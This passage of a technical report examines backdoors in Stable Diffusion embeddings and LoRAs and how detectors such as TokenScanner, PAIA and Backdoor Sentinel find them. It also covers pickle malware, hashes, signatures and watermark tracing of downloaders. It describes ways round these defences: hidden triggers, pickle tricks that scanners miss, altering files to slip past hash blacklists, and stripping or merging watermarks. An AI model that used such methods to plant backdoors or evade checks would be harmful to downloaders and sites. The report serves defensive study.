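No list of words covers every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 400 million two-word triggers. Other attacks in Li and colleagues' tests used an invisible character or the letter "ô" in place of "o", which an inspector working from a dictionary would not try.

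Time and false alarms also limit the search. BlackMirror takes about 25 seconds per prompt, so testing 500 words would take three and a half hours, and testing 20,000 would take almost six days. If it flagged 13% of harmless prompts, as in the backpack test, someone would have to check around 2,700 false alarms from the longer search.

A guided search needs fewer attempts but requires the inspector to know what he is looking for. Yuan and colleagues tried two published methods that adjust a prompt step by step until the model produces a chosen subject. On LoRAs of celebrities, these took 15 to 34 minutes per subject. The best combination of search method and image classifier was right 75% of the time, and the others were right 51% to 59% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With an embedding, such a search could also mislead the inspector, because the base model can draw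 many harmful things without S*. To check whether S* was responsible, he would need to run each prompt again with an ordinary word in its place.

### Measuring changes in the model's weights

TokenScanner, Liu and Zhang's detector, avoids the search by testing a LoRA against the entire dictionary in between 0.4 and 3.4 seconds. It uses a trace that training leaves in the weights. If the trigger appears in many training captions, each one adds a small correction in nearly the same direction, and the total correction is approximately

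ΔW ≈ −η (Σᵢ δᵢ) h̄ᵀ

where ΔW is the change in a weight matrix, η is the size of each training step, δᵢ is the error signal from example i, and h̄ is the average encoded form of the trigger. Multiplying ΔW by the encoded form of any word gives a large result if that word resembles the trigger and a small one otherwise. The program does this for every word and ranks the results. For LoRAs that alter the text encoder, it also measures how far each word's encoded form has moved.

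Liu and Zhang tested TokenScanner on 840 backdoored LoRAs and 840 popular ones from sharing sites. It flagged 97% of the backdoored files and 11% of the popular ones, and the trigger was among its top five candidates in 99% of cases. TokenScanner can't do this for an embedding, which doesn't change the base model's weights. The weight change ΔW is therefore zero, and so is every word's score. Comparing the text encoder before and after, as Chen and Zhu did with RickRolling, also gives zero, because an embedding doesn't change the encoder.

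Checking the text encoder's output could still help. The prompt reaches the frozen denoising network only through that output, so if "burning" turns a tower into a teapot, the difference must already be there. An inspector could run the encoder on S* with each word in the dictionary, which is much faster than generating pictures, and then generate pictures only for the words that change the encoded S* in an unusual way. This would require a benign embedding for comparison, since overlong vectors behave oddly even when they hide nothing. No one appears to have published such a scan.

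### The PAIA concept audit

Yuan and colleagues' concept audit, PAIA (Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing), tests whether a customised model can produce one particular thing, such as a given celebrity. This is a narrower question than whether a file has a backdoor. The auditor supplies about ten pictures of that thing. PAIA doesn't generate any pictures or need the words that activate the file.

The test relies on the prompt losing influence during denoising. The sensitivity of cross-attention's output to the prompt depends partly on diag(S) − SSᵀ, where S holds the softmax weights for one cell of the image grid. This quantity is zero when all the weight falls on a single position. Yuan and colleagues found that in the late denoising steps, nearly all of the weight falls on the token that marks the start of the prompt. By then the model depends mostly on the partly denoised image, so a wrong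 or missing prompt does little harm to the test.

PAIA adds noise to a picture and compares how well the customised model and the base model estimate that noise:

L_t = E[‖ε_W′(z_t, p) − ε‖² − ‖ε_W(z_t, p) − ε‖²]

W′ is the customised weights, W is the base model's weights, and p is the encoded prompt. The other symbols mean the same as in textual inversion. If the customised model has learned the subject, its error on pictures of that subject should fall relative to the base model's, so L_t should be lower for those pictures than for unrelated ones.

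The difference is clearest in the early steps, when the broad content of the picture takes shape, but the prompt also has the most influence then. Yuan and colleagues therefore restore the base model's cross-attention weights for the early half of the process, so that only changes elsewhere in the network affect the result. They use all of the customised weights for the late half. A program first learns the typical values of L_t from 100 or more unrelated pictures, then checks whether the ten pictures of the subject stand out.

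PAIA was tested on 320 models customised for the study and on 690 LoRAs from Civitai. In the main tests on the study's own models, it was right 92% of the time for both celebrities and cartoon characters. On the Civitai files, accuracy ranged from 93% for film subjects to 97% for cartoons. Many of the errors involved closely related subjects, such as characters from the same film.

The reported speed-up of 18 to 40 times depends on checking the same file for several subjects, because the measurements on unrelated pictures take most of the time and the auditor can reuse them. The first check took 483 seconds, which is only about two to four times faster than the guided searches. With reuse, checking for a celebrity took 54 seconds. At that rate, checking one file for 1,000 forbidden subjects would take 15 hours.

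For an embedding, the formula fails completely. W′ and W are the same, so the two errors cancel and L_t is zero for every picture. An auditor would have to compare two prompts instead of two models:

D_t = E[‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c("a photo of S*")) − ε‖² − ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c("a photo of a thing")) − ε‖²]

If S* encodes the subject, it should help the model estimate the noise in pictures of that subject, and D_t should be negative. This is plausible because textual inversion minimises the first term during training. But the test would lose PAIA's main advantage. An embedding affects the picture only through the prompt, so its influence fades in the late steps that PAIA uses to avoid depending on the prompt. The auditor would have to rely on earlier steps, where the prompt's wording matters.

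A test of this kind could confirm that a label is false if the auditor guessed both the real subject and the word that triggers it. To find a teapot behind "burning", for example, he would need pictures of teapots and a caption containing "burning". Yuan and colleagues limit their claims to creators who are not trying to evade an audit. Accuracy stayed at 92% or above when they tested models in which an unrelated word called up the subject, but they leave deliberate concealment to later work.

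### Watching the noise estimates

Wang and colleagues, whose repair method could also threaten protective backdoors, begin by detecting the backdoor from the noise estimates that the model produces as it draws. Their detector, part of *Backdoor Sentinel*, measures how much the estimate changes from one step to the next:

TNC_t = MSE(ε̂_t, ε̂_{t−1})

MSE is the average squared difference between two successive estimates. The estimates change smoothly with ordinary prompts, but when a prompt contains the trigger, the backdoor pulls the picture towards the attacker's target and the MSE jumps at certain steps.

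To set the threshold for a jump, the detector runs 500 clean prompts and records the average μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of TNC_t at each step. It flags a prompt if TNC_t exceeds μ_t + k_t·σ_t at any step it checks. The multiplier k_t ranges from 2.5, where the estimates vary a lot, to 6, where they vary little. The clean prompts have to use the same guidance setting, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt, as the prompts being tested, because accuracy dropped sharply when the settings differed.

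Across five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the detector classified 86% of prompts correctly. For Huang and colleagues' attack, it scored 75%, among its weakest results, on a test set of half triggered and half clean prompts. On Stable Diffusion XL, the figure was 68%. Wang and colleagues tested only the DreamBooth version, which changes the model's weights. They did not test textual inversion or a lone embedding file.

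The method might not work on embeddings. The jump may occur because retrained weights pull the picture away from the path the original model would have taken. An embedding leaves the weights unchanged, so a vector that encodes a teapot may lead to a teapot without any jump. Harmless embeddings might cause jumps, because their vectors are much longer than those of the words in the 500 clean prompts. Like BlackMirror, the detector can find conditional behaviour only if the inspector types the trigger.

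### Why creators should disclose protective backdoors

Even a perfect detector would find protective backdoors along with malicious ones. Li and colleagues define a backdoored model as one that follows ordinary prompts correctly but produces content of the attacker's choice when a trigger is present. A THEMIS embedding works the same way, except that the person who chooses the content is not an attacker. A site that deleted every backdoored file would therefore also remove these protected embeddings, while leaving unprotected ones available.

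The trigger is a better clue to the creator's purpose than the target image, which is unreliable. A company's logo looks as harmless as a teapot, but a dishonest creator might insert it as free advertising. Blocking "naked" is easier to justify than blocking "birthday", but some triggers are ambiguous. A creator who blocks "protest" on an embedding of a public square may want to prevent false news or pictures of real protests, and the file contains the same kind of numbers either way.

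If the creator publishes the blacklist and the target images, a site can run the listed words and confirm that they work as described. At BlackMirror's speed, ten words would take about four minutes. Any other word that sets off a backdoor then needs an explanation. If "fiery" produces the same teapot as the listed word "fire", the backdoor has probably spread to a synonym. An unlisted word is much more suspicious if it produces a different picture or has no connection to the list.

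Publishing the list also helps honest downloaders, who would otherwise take an unexpected teapot for a fault. The main objection is that it also shows dishonest ones which words the creator forgot. They could find this out by trying a few prompts, so the list mainly saves them some effort. A creator who is worried about this could publish only the general subjects, such as fire and nudity, and give the full list to the sharing site.

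A dishonest creator can disclose a plausible blacklist but leave out one trigger. The inspector must then still search the unlisted words, with the same 2.5% chance as before of finding a single trigger in 500 random attempts.

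## What do file scans, hashes and signatures prove?

Sharing sites scan uploads for malware and record a hash of each file, and some publishers also sign their releases. These checks cover the file's format and whether its bytes have changed. A file can pass all of them whatever numbers its vector contains, so they can't rule out a false label or a hidden trigger.

### Pickle and safetensors

Many older embeddings are pickle files, usually with names ending in .pt or .bin. Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects, and a pickle file is a list of instructions that the loading program follows to rebuild one. Most of the instructions restore numbers and text, but some import a function from the software on the user's computer and call it. Pickle allows this because complicated objects may need a function to rebuild them. The loader can't distinguish such a function from one that deletes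 files or opens a connection to a stranger's computer.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file can't contain functions of its own. But it can contain a program as plain text and pass that text to a built-in Python function that runs it. The program runs while the file is loading, before the user has typed a prompt, and can do whatever the user's account can do.

Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, contains no instructions for a computer to run. Each file has a short text header followed by grids of numbers. The header lists each grid's name, size and number type, along with any notes the creator added. The loader only copies the numbers into memory, so an attacker would have to find a bug in the loader itself to run code. Hugging Face says the security firm Trail of Bits has audited the format.

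Pickle files are still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). *PickleBall* (2025) notes that publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle copy as well. A downloader who has the choice should take the safetensors copy. Nothing is lost with an embedding, because the program needs only the vector and its name.

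### What a pickle scanner looks for

A pickle scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and lists the functions the file would import. It then checks those functions against a list of dangerous functions, a list of harmless ones, or both.

An attacker can get past a scanner that checks for a list of dangerous functions by using one that isn't on the list. Researchers at JFrog, a software security company, got a test file past Hugging Face's scan by using a standard Python module that the scan did not flag. The scanner Fickling instead allows only functions known to be harmless, according to Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025).

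Strict lists cause false alarms. When Qin and colleagues ran three scanners on 706 harmless files, Fickling flagged nearly all of them. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 (25%), including all 21 files in the study that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". A harmless file and a malicious one can import the same function and use it differently, so the function's name alone doesn't show whether a file is malicious. An embedding should cause fewer false alarms than a whole model, since rebuilding one small grid of numbers takes very few functions, but Qin and colleagues didn't test embeddings separately.

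Scanners can also miss the dangerous instructions. A pickle file may sit inside an archive that the loading program opens but the scanner doesn't. None of the three scanners, PickleScan, Fickling and ModelScan, could process any of the test files that used this trick. Python also lets a pickle file refer to a function by a code number, and a malicious file can reassign that number to another function while the file loads. PickleScan flagged every test file of this kind, but ModelScan missed them all and Fickling failed to scan them.

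DITTO, Qin and colleagues' own scanner, simulates the whole loading process and then assesses how the file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious files in a test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. The malicious files represented attacks the researchers already knew about, so a new kind of attack might still get through.

### Scanning in practice

In February 2024, JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained harmful code. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes one, uploaded by a new user called baller423, that gave a remote machine control of any computer that loaded it. JFrog connected a decoy computer to an attacker's server, but it received no commands before the connection ended a day later.

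The figure of 100 probably overstates the number of criminals. JFrog says it counted only real, harmful payloads, but in the same report it attributes most "malicious" uploads to researchers and bug hunters, and some of their code only opened the calculator. The address in baller423's file belonged to a South Korean research network. At the time, Hugging Face marked such files as unsafe but still let people download them.

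*SafePickle* (2026) reports that 95% of malicious models on Hugging Face still use pickle. The cases in JFrog's report are whole models, but an embedding saved as a pickle file can carry the same kind of malicious code.

Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time someone changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. If the scanner finds an unsafe file, the site displays a warning. A file with no badge may still be in the queue, or its scan may have failed, so a missing warning doesn't mean the file passed the scan. The site uses ClamAV, an antivirus program that doesn't detect pickle attacks, and a separate scan of pickle imports, which Hugging Face's documentation calls "not 100% foolproof".

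Hugging Face also publishes scan results from two outside companies, JFrog and Protect AI. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in model files, because such code is not always malicious. Protect AI's Guardian covers pickle and several other formats. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared Hugging Face with TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub, Kaggle and PyTorch Hub, and found active, documented scanning only on Hugging Face.

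That comparison did not cover Civitai, which also scans files. Each file's record in Civitai's *Model versions* has fields for the results of a pickle scan and a virus scan, and the site offers a ClamAV scan as a separate service. Civitai treats embeddings as an ordinary model type, so the same fields should apply to them.

A smaller site, Arc en Ciel, has gone further and stopped delivering pickle files. Its *Model Safety & Download Verification* reports 16,064 downloadable versions on 5 October 2026, none in pickle format, and the site blocks any file without a clean scan. No outside auditor has checked the site's figures. For an embedding, excluding pickle files works better than any scanner because it removes the instructions that a scanner might misjudge.

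### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from every byte of a file. SHA-256, the most common kind, produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the hash of a downloaded embedding matches the one its creator published, the download is identical to the file the creator hashed.

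The comparison is only as reliable as the source of the published hash. A site calculates the hash from whatever file it holds, so if an intruder takes over the creator's account and replaces the embedding, the page will show the replacement's hash and the download will match it. To notice the change, the downloader needs a hash from before the intrusion or from somewhere else, such as the creator's own website.

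Some fingerprints on a model page are too weak to rule out a substituted file. Civitai calculates six kinds, listed in its *ModelHash*, and some are short codes for looking up files. In its example record, AutoV2 is the first ten characters of the SHA-256. Ten characters allow about a trillion combinations, which a modern graphics card can probably search in minutes. CRC32, another of the six, detects accidental damage but doesn't protect against deliberate forgery. A downloader worried about substitution should compare the full SHA-256 or BLAKE3 value.

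### Signatures

A digital signature adds a name to the hash. The creator has a pair of matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Signing and checking work as follows:

s = Sign(private key, H(file))

Verify(public key, H(file), s) = yes or no

H(file) is the file's hash and s is the signature. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes the check, and a signature made for one file fails for any other. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the key signed exactly these bytes.

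The downloader still has to know whose key made the signature. Sigstore, a free signing service, has the signer log in to an existing account. It then issues a certificate tying that account to the signature and records the event in a public log, which anyone can check during verification, as *Sentry* (2025) describes. The certificate identifies the account, but the account may not be traceable to a person.

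A signature doesn't show that the signer is honest. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied compressed copies of language models, which people other than the original developers often publish. They point out that a dishonest publisher can put a valid signature on a backdoored file. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, gives an example from outside AI, the SolarWinds attack, in which malicious software went unnoticed for months partly because it had a valid signature. Pearcy's employer, HiddenLayer, sells a model scanner, so it benefits from the conclusion that signed files still need scanning, but the example supports that conclusion.

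### Training records

A training record is the creator's account of the images, base model, starting word and number of steps he used to make the embedding. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) calls this kind of account a provenance claim, in which a named party states what process and inputs produced the model. The coalition is an industry group that includes Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA staff.

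Creators can put some of this information in the header of a safetensors file, and Civitai has a tool that extracts it. The header is ordinary text that anyone can edit. A signature over the whole file would reveal later edits, but it wouldn't show whether the information was true when the creator signed it.

An inspector could, in principle, check a record by repeating the process it describes and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai tried this for compressed language models. None of the 198 popular repositories they examined recorded everything needed to reproduce its file byte for byte. In a trial on four that disclosed their main inputs, they could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files at issue from the published details alone. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files matched on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

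Compression is easier to reproduce because it follows fixed rules. Textual inversion picks noise, time steps and captions at random thousands of times, so an inspector would need the theme images, the sequence of random numbers, and the same software on similar hardware to get the same bytes. A creator whose subject is a private person also has a good reason not to publish the photographs. An inspector who accepts a similar vector instead of an identical one can't use the hash and has to judge the pictures the vector produces.

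A creator could publish the hashes of the theme images and keep the images private. In a dispute, he could show the images to an auditor. This would prove that he had chosen them before publication, but not that he had trained on them.

### Who signs models today

The main effort to make signing routine comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, which released its signing software in April 2025 and a standard format in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format: a signed model comes with a list of its files and their hashes, and one signature covers the whole list. The signature is a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model. The format works with files of any type and size, so it would work for an embedding without changes. When they announced it, Maruseac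 and colleagues listed details of the training data as a future addition.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* uses a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, as its example. The signature identifies NVIDIA as the publisher of that copy but gives no evidence about how the model was trained.

Google's Kaggle has tried a system that would suit amateurs better. The prototype, described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and shows visitors whether the signature is valid. On a site for embeddings, the same system would show which account uploaded a file, but not whether the account's owner had trained the embedding or copied it from someone else.

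As of December 2026, no sharing site appears to apply the OpenSSF format to embeddings. Civitai's file records have scan results and hashes but no field for a signature. Hugging Face comes closest, because it lets users sign repository changes with a personal key, including changes that include an embedding. Signing is optional, and Hugging Face warns that it proves where a file came from, not that the file is safe. Anyone can already sign an embedding with the free OpenSSF software and publish the signature beside it.

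### A false label that passes every check

Suppose a creator trains an embedding for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on five photographs of a dog. He saves it in safetensors format, and the file contains 768 numbers and a short header. He describes the embedding as a blue teapot, signs the file with his own account, adds a signed training record that lists five photographs of a teapot, and uploads everything.

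| Check | Result | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle scan | Nothing found | The file has no instructions that could run code |
| Virus scan | Clean | The file matches no known malware |
| SHA-256 | Match | The downloader has the same file that the creator uploaded |
| Signature | Valid | The creator's account signed this file |
| Training record | Valid signature | The creator claims to have used teapot photographs |

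File scans, hashes and signatures can all give correct results for an embedding that is labelled as a teapot but draws a dog. The scans would give the same results for an embedding that does draw a teapot, because both files have the same format and number of bytes. The only way to tell them apart is to test what the vector does. Embeddings with a hidden trigger or a protective backdoor would also pass these checks.

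### What the checks are still good for

Malware is worse than a wrong picture because it can steal passwords or destroy files. Accepting only safetensors embeddings removes almost all of the malware risk and has no drawbacks. A scanner is mainly useful for old pickle files that nobody has converted.

Hashes and signatures also make other tests more useful. If a reviewer generates pictures from an embedding and publishes the results with the file's SHA-256 hash, anyone can confirm that they have the file the reviewer tested. Without the hash, the creator could submit a harmless embedding for review and later replace it undetected. Downloaders can also record the hash of a file that works well and check it after every update to see whether the file has changed.

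Hashes also make it possible to recall a bad file. Civitai lets anyone look up files by hash, up to 100 per request, and the record shows whether moderators have taken the model down. A downloader could check a whole folder of old embeddings this way. If the lookup finds nothing, the downloader learns little, because the file may come from another site or its creator may have withdrawn it.

The same exactness makes a hash blacklist easy to evade. Each number in the vector has 32 bits, and changing the last bit alters the number by at most one part in eight million. A program that runs the model in 16-bit precision will usually round the difference away, so the pictures stay the same. But about half of the 256 bits in the file's SHA-256 hash flip, so the file no longer matches the blacklist. Renaming the file doesn't change the hash, but editing one letter of a note in the header does, even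 though the vector stays the same.

A site can't keep up with altered copies by adding their hashes to its blacklist. Changing or keeping the last bit of each of the 768 numbers gives 2⁷⁶⁸ versions, all of which produce practically the same images. A hash blacklist therefore stops people from sharing exact copies of a banned file, knowingly or not, but it won't stop someone who is trying to get round it. To catch altered copies, the site would have to compare the vectors themselves, as Xu and colleagues' program does. A one-bit change barely alters a vector's direction.

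Signatures make it harder for a creator to deny what he published. The Coalition for Secure AI expects downloaders to decide which signers they trust and to stop trusting anyone who makes a false claim. In the teapot example, the signed description and training record would be good evidence against the creator once someone had generated a picture.

Signing deters only people who have something to lose under the name they sign with. After the baller423 model disappeared in 2024, JFrog found the same malicious code in a model called baller13 from a user called star23, possibly the same person. If both models had been signed, both signatures would have been valid, and a downloader who distrusted the first account would have had no warning about the second. A site can reduce the problem by making new accounts harder to open or showing how long a signer has been publishing.

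## Can an image be traced to the embedding that made it?

A hash or signature identifies an embedding file but leaves no trace in the pictures people make with it. Concept watermarking is meant to leave one. The creator produces many copies of an embedding, each with a different serial number in its vector, and a program called a decoder reads the number back from a finished picture. *Catch You Everything Everywhere* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and their later version appeared at a 2025 workshop as *Tracing the Misuse of Personalized Textual Embeddings for Text-to-Image Models*.

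The creator uploads the copies and the decoder to a sharing site. The site gives each registered downloader a different copy and records which account received which number. If a fake picture of the subject being arrested appears online, the site runs the decoder on it and looks up the account that received the decoded number. THEMIS uses a blacklist to try to prevent misuse, whereas concept watermarking lets downloaders make any picture and is meant to identify the downloader afterwards.

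### Writing a number into the vector

Feng and colleagues first added standard invisible watermarks to the theme images and trained ordinary embeddings on them. With each of the three watermarks they tried, about half the bits they read from the generated images were wrong, which is no better than chance. The embeddings had learned the subject but not the watermark.

Their own method starts from a finished embedding and doesn't need the theme images. A site could therefore apply it to embeddings it already hosts, which it can't do with THEMIS. For each embedding, the method trains two neural networks:

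- The encoder takes the original vector and a serial number and produces a slightly different vector. If the vector has 768 numbers and the serial number has eight bits, the program repeats the bits 96 times so that the two inputs are the same length.
- The decoder takes a picture and gives two scores for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1. The higher score decides the bit.

The base model stays frozen. In each round of training, the encoder makes several marked vectors with random serial numbers. The base model draws one picture with the original vector and one with each marked vector, and the decoder tries to read the numbers. The program then adjusts both networks to reduce

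L = L_msg + L_clip + λ·L_reg + μ·L_cst

The four terms have these meanings:

- L_msg measures the decoder's reading errors. It equals −(1/q) Σⱼ [mⱼ log pⱼ + (1 − mⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ)], where q is the number of bits, mⱼ is the true value of bit j, and pⱼ is the probability the decoder gives to that bit being 1.
- L_clip is minus the average CLIP similarity between the marked pictures and the unmarked one. It keeps the subject recognisable.
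- L_reg = ‖v − E(v, m)‖² is the squared distance between the original vector v and the encoder's output for serial number m.
- L_cst is the average cosine between the directions in which different serial numbers move the vector. Reducing it spreads the copies out, so that a small change to one copy is less likely to make its number look like another.

The first two terms conflict because a mark that altered the whole picture would be easy to read but would spoil the likeness. L_reg has a large weight early in training, which keeps the marked vectors close to the original. After the distance has been small enough for 200 rounds, the program drops this term so that the encoder can move the vector further to make the number readable.

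To adjust the encoder, the program must calculate how a small change in the vector would change the finished picture. Tracing that effect back through every denoising step would take too much memory, so Feng and colleagues trace it through only the last three. The prompt has little influence in these late steps, when the model refines the details, so training on them should teach the encoder to put the number in the details without changing the content.

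The little influence that remains seems to be enough. In a test on one embedding, the decoder recovered the whole serial number from 18% of pictures when training used only the last step, 23% with the last two and 98% with the last three. All three versions trained for 10,000 rounds, so the first two might have improved with more training.

The encoder's design also matters. Feng and colleagues chose a U-Net, the same general design as the denoising network in Stable Diffusion. Replacing it with a fixed noise pattern for each serial number cut the share of numbers recovered to 38%. With a simpler network the share was 97%, but the pseudo-word combined less well with the rest of the prompt.

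### How often the decoder reads the number correctly

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5, eight-bit serial numbers and ten embeddings (five of people, two of art styles and three of objects). With plain prompts, the decoder misread 0.3% of the bits and recovered the full serial number from 97.4% of the pictures.

The watermark changed the pictures only slightly. On a scale where 100 means identical, the CLIP similarity between pictures from marked and unmarked copies averaged 79.7. Two sets of pictures from the same unmarked copy scored 81.5, so most of the difference comes from the random noise each picture starts from. The pictures' similarity to the prompt fell from 25.5 to 24.8. Feng and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the pictures, and CLIP scores could miss a small change to a face.

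| Condition | Bits misread | Whole number recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts, no changes | 0.3% | 97.4% |
| Varied prompts | 3.6% | 83.7% |
| Other denoising procedures (samplers) | 0.3–0.5% | 96.4–97.7% |
| 14 to 50 denoising steps | 0.3–0.8% | 94.4–97.4% |
| Weaker or stronger guidance by the prompt | 0.2–0.9% | 93.3–98.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead of 1.5 | 1.7% | 87.5% |
| JPEG compression | 1.9% | 89.2% |
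| Blurring | 1.5% | 90.6% |
| Colour changes | 3.1% | 91.1% |
| Cropping and resizing | 3.6% | 80.8% |
| Added noise | 5.3% | 78.2% |

The result for varied prompts is probably closest to real use. A language model wrote 64 prompts for each kind of subject, such as "a photo of [name] playing guitar in the forest". The decoder also did well on three prompts for images of the subject naked, arrested or in jail, misreading at most 0.3% of bits. It made more mistakes with people than with objects or styles, which matters because pictures of people can do the most harm.

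The published figures for rotated pictures can't both be right. Feng and colleagues report that the decoder misread 1.3% of the bits and recovered the full eight-bit number from 80.8% of the pictures. But if the other 19.2% each had at least one wrong bit, at least 2.4% of all the bits were wrong.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 are closely related, so the test of model versions is easy. Feng and colleagues expect worse results on heavily customised models, but give no figures. The evidence for LoRAs is better. *AuthenLoRA* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four marked LoRAs on six base models, some realistic and some cartoonish. Even in the worst combination, the decoder read 93% of the bits correctly.

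### Attempts to remove the mark

The watermark is much weaker against a downloader who alters the vector itself. Feng and colleagues tried three kinds of alteration. The decoder still recovered 95% of the serial numbers after one of them, but only 34% and 27% after the other two. They argue that an attacker can't remove the watermark without making the likeness worse, but their averages don't support this well. In the two successful attacks, the likeness score fell by 2.0 and 1.3 points, about as much as it had fallen when they added the watermark. Images made with the altered embeddings also matched the prompt better than before the attack.

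A downloader could instead generate pictures with the marked copy and train a new embedding on them. In a test of only one embedding, the decoder still recovered the serial number from 93.8% of the new embedding's pictures. The watermark probably survives because it has become part of the subject's appearance, which is what textual inversion learns. The new embedding responded less well to prompts.

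### How likely is a wrong accusation?

Eight bits give 2⁸ = 256 serial numbers. Feng and colleagues reserve 00000000 for unmarked pictures, so a site can tell 255 downloaders apart.

An innocent downloader can be blamed in two ways. One is a false positive, in which the decoder finds a serial number in a picture that has none, such as a real photograph. The other is a false accusation, which *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) defines as identifying the wrong user of a marked model.

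If the decoder gives random bits for an unmarked picture, the chance that at least k of them match one particular serial number is

P = Σᵢ C(8, i)/2⁸, with i running from k to 8

where C(8, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of eight. The chance of blaming somebody grows with the number of copies in circulation:

| Matching bits required | One particular downloader | Any of 20 downloaders | Any of 255 downloaders |
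|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 0.4% | 8% | 99.6% |
| At least 7 | 3.5% | about 50% | 100% |
| At least 6 | 14.5% | about 96% | 100% |

With all 255 numbers in use, even a perfect match would therefore not be evidence that a picture was marked. Feng and colleagues address this by training the decoder further so that it outputs 00000000 for unmarked pictures. They then tested 1,000 unmarked pictures with all 255 copies in circulation, and 2.83% matched a downloader. Shi and colleagues used the same idea for LoRAs. Their decoder had found a number in 100% of unmarked pictures, and this fell to about 1%.

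False accusations depend on how often the decoder misreads a marked picture. Feng and colleagues estimate the chance as

P = (1 − SR) · n/2^q

where SR is the share of numbers the decoder recovers completely, n is the number of copies issued, and q is the number of bits. With 255 copies, the chance is 2.6% for plain prompts and 16% for varied ones. With 20 copies, it falls to 0.2% and 1.3%.

The formula assumes that every wrong number is equally likely, but in the plain-prompt test the decoder usually got just one bit wrong. A creator could therefore issue only numbers with an even number of 1s. Any two of these differ in at least two bits, so a single misread bit gives a number that nobody has. But then only 127 downloaders can have their own copy.

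These error rates are serious when most of the pictures a site checks are unmarked. Suppose a site has issued all 255 copies and checks 1,000 pictures, 100 of them from marked copies used with varied prompts. It would name the right account for about 84 of the 100 and a wrong one for most of the other 16. About 25 of the 900 unmarked pictures would also match an account, so roughly a third of the accusations would be wrong. The site would have a stronger case if several pictures from the same source all gave the same number.

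### Why not use a longer number?

Fernandez and colleagues use a 48-bit mark. To keep false positives below one in a million, they require 41 matching bits when there is one user and 44 when there are 1,000. In their tests with 100,000 users, they identified the right user from 98% of unedited pictures and never named a wrong one. But their mark is in the part of the image generator that turns the compressed grid into a picture. This doesn't help the creator of an embedding, because the downloader gets that part with the base model, from somewhere else.

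A single vector has limited room for a serial number. When Feng and colleagues increased the serial number on one embedding from eight bits to 12, enough for 4,095 downloaders, the rate of complete recovery fell from 98.0% to 90.6%. They suggest using more vectors for each pseudo-word but report no test of this. Three vectors carrying eight bits each would allow more than 16 million serial numbers.

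LoRAs can carry 48 bits, though they need a lot of space. Shi and colleagues got 95% of the bits right with an 83-megabyte LoRA, but only 58% when they halved its size. Embeddings work differently from LoRAs, so this doesn't set a limit for them. It suggests, however, that 48 bits would be hard to fit in a three-kilobyte file that also has to hold a likeness.

### Downloaders who combine their copies

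Two downloaders could try to hide their serial numbers by merging their copies. Feng and colleagues did not test this. The closest evidence comes from *AquaLoRA* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author and describes a 48-bit watermark for customised image models. When the researchers merged two marked models, the decoder was at least 96% accurate on bits that had the same value in both models, but its output was random for the rest.

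Embeddings might behave differently, but if they don't, an eight-bit serial number would give innocent downloaders very little protection. Two random serial numbers differ in four bits on average. The decoder would read the four shared bits and guess the rest, so it could produce any of 16 numbers, only two of which belong to the people who merged their copies. If every number were in use, the site would blame an innocent downloader about 14 times out of 16. Pictures made with the merged copy would probably decode to different numbers, which could at least warn the site that something was wrong.

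Research on other kinds of model has found the same weakness. *BlackCATT* (2026) studied models that several organisations train together, each holding its own marked copy. Ordinary marks identified a single participant who leaked a copy, but failed when participants combined their copies. Special codes can identify members of such a group, but they generally need far more than eight bits.

### From a serial number to a person

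Even a correct reading identifies only a copy of the embedding, which the site's records connect to an account. The account holder may have given the file to a friend, or someone may have stolen it. If a downloader reposts their copy on another site, every picture made with it will carry that downloader's number. An account opened with a false name and a disposable email address may not reveal who holds it.

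The evidence also depends on the honesty of the creator and the site. Both have every marked copy, so either could make a picture that would be traced to a downloader of their choice. A downloader who denies making a picture could reasonably raise this in their defence. Feng and colleagues assume that the site is honest because it wants to protect its reputation. *ZK-Trace* (2026), a tracing scheme for models that detect interference with satellite navigation, has the same limitation. Its server keeps every copy it issues, so nobody can tell whether the server or the recipient leaked one.

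Tracing begins only after somebody has made a harmful picture and the site has found it. It can help stop a repeat offender, and the risk of discovery may deter people who registered under their real names. But tracing can't withdraw a fake nude that is already circulating and, like a blacklist, does nothing about unprotected copies of the embedding that people already have.

No sharing site appears to have adopted concept watermarking by December 2026. Storing 255 copies of a three-kilobyte embedding would take less than a megabyte, but a site would have to require an account for every download, and it would run out of eight-bit numbers after 255 downloaders. Each copy would also have a different hash, so downloaders could no longer check that they had the same file as a reviewer.

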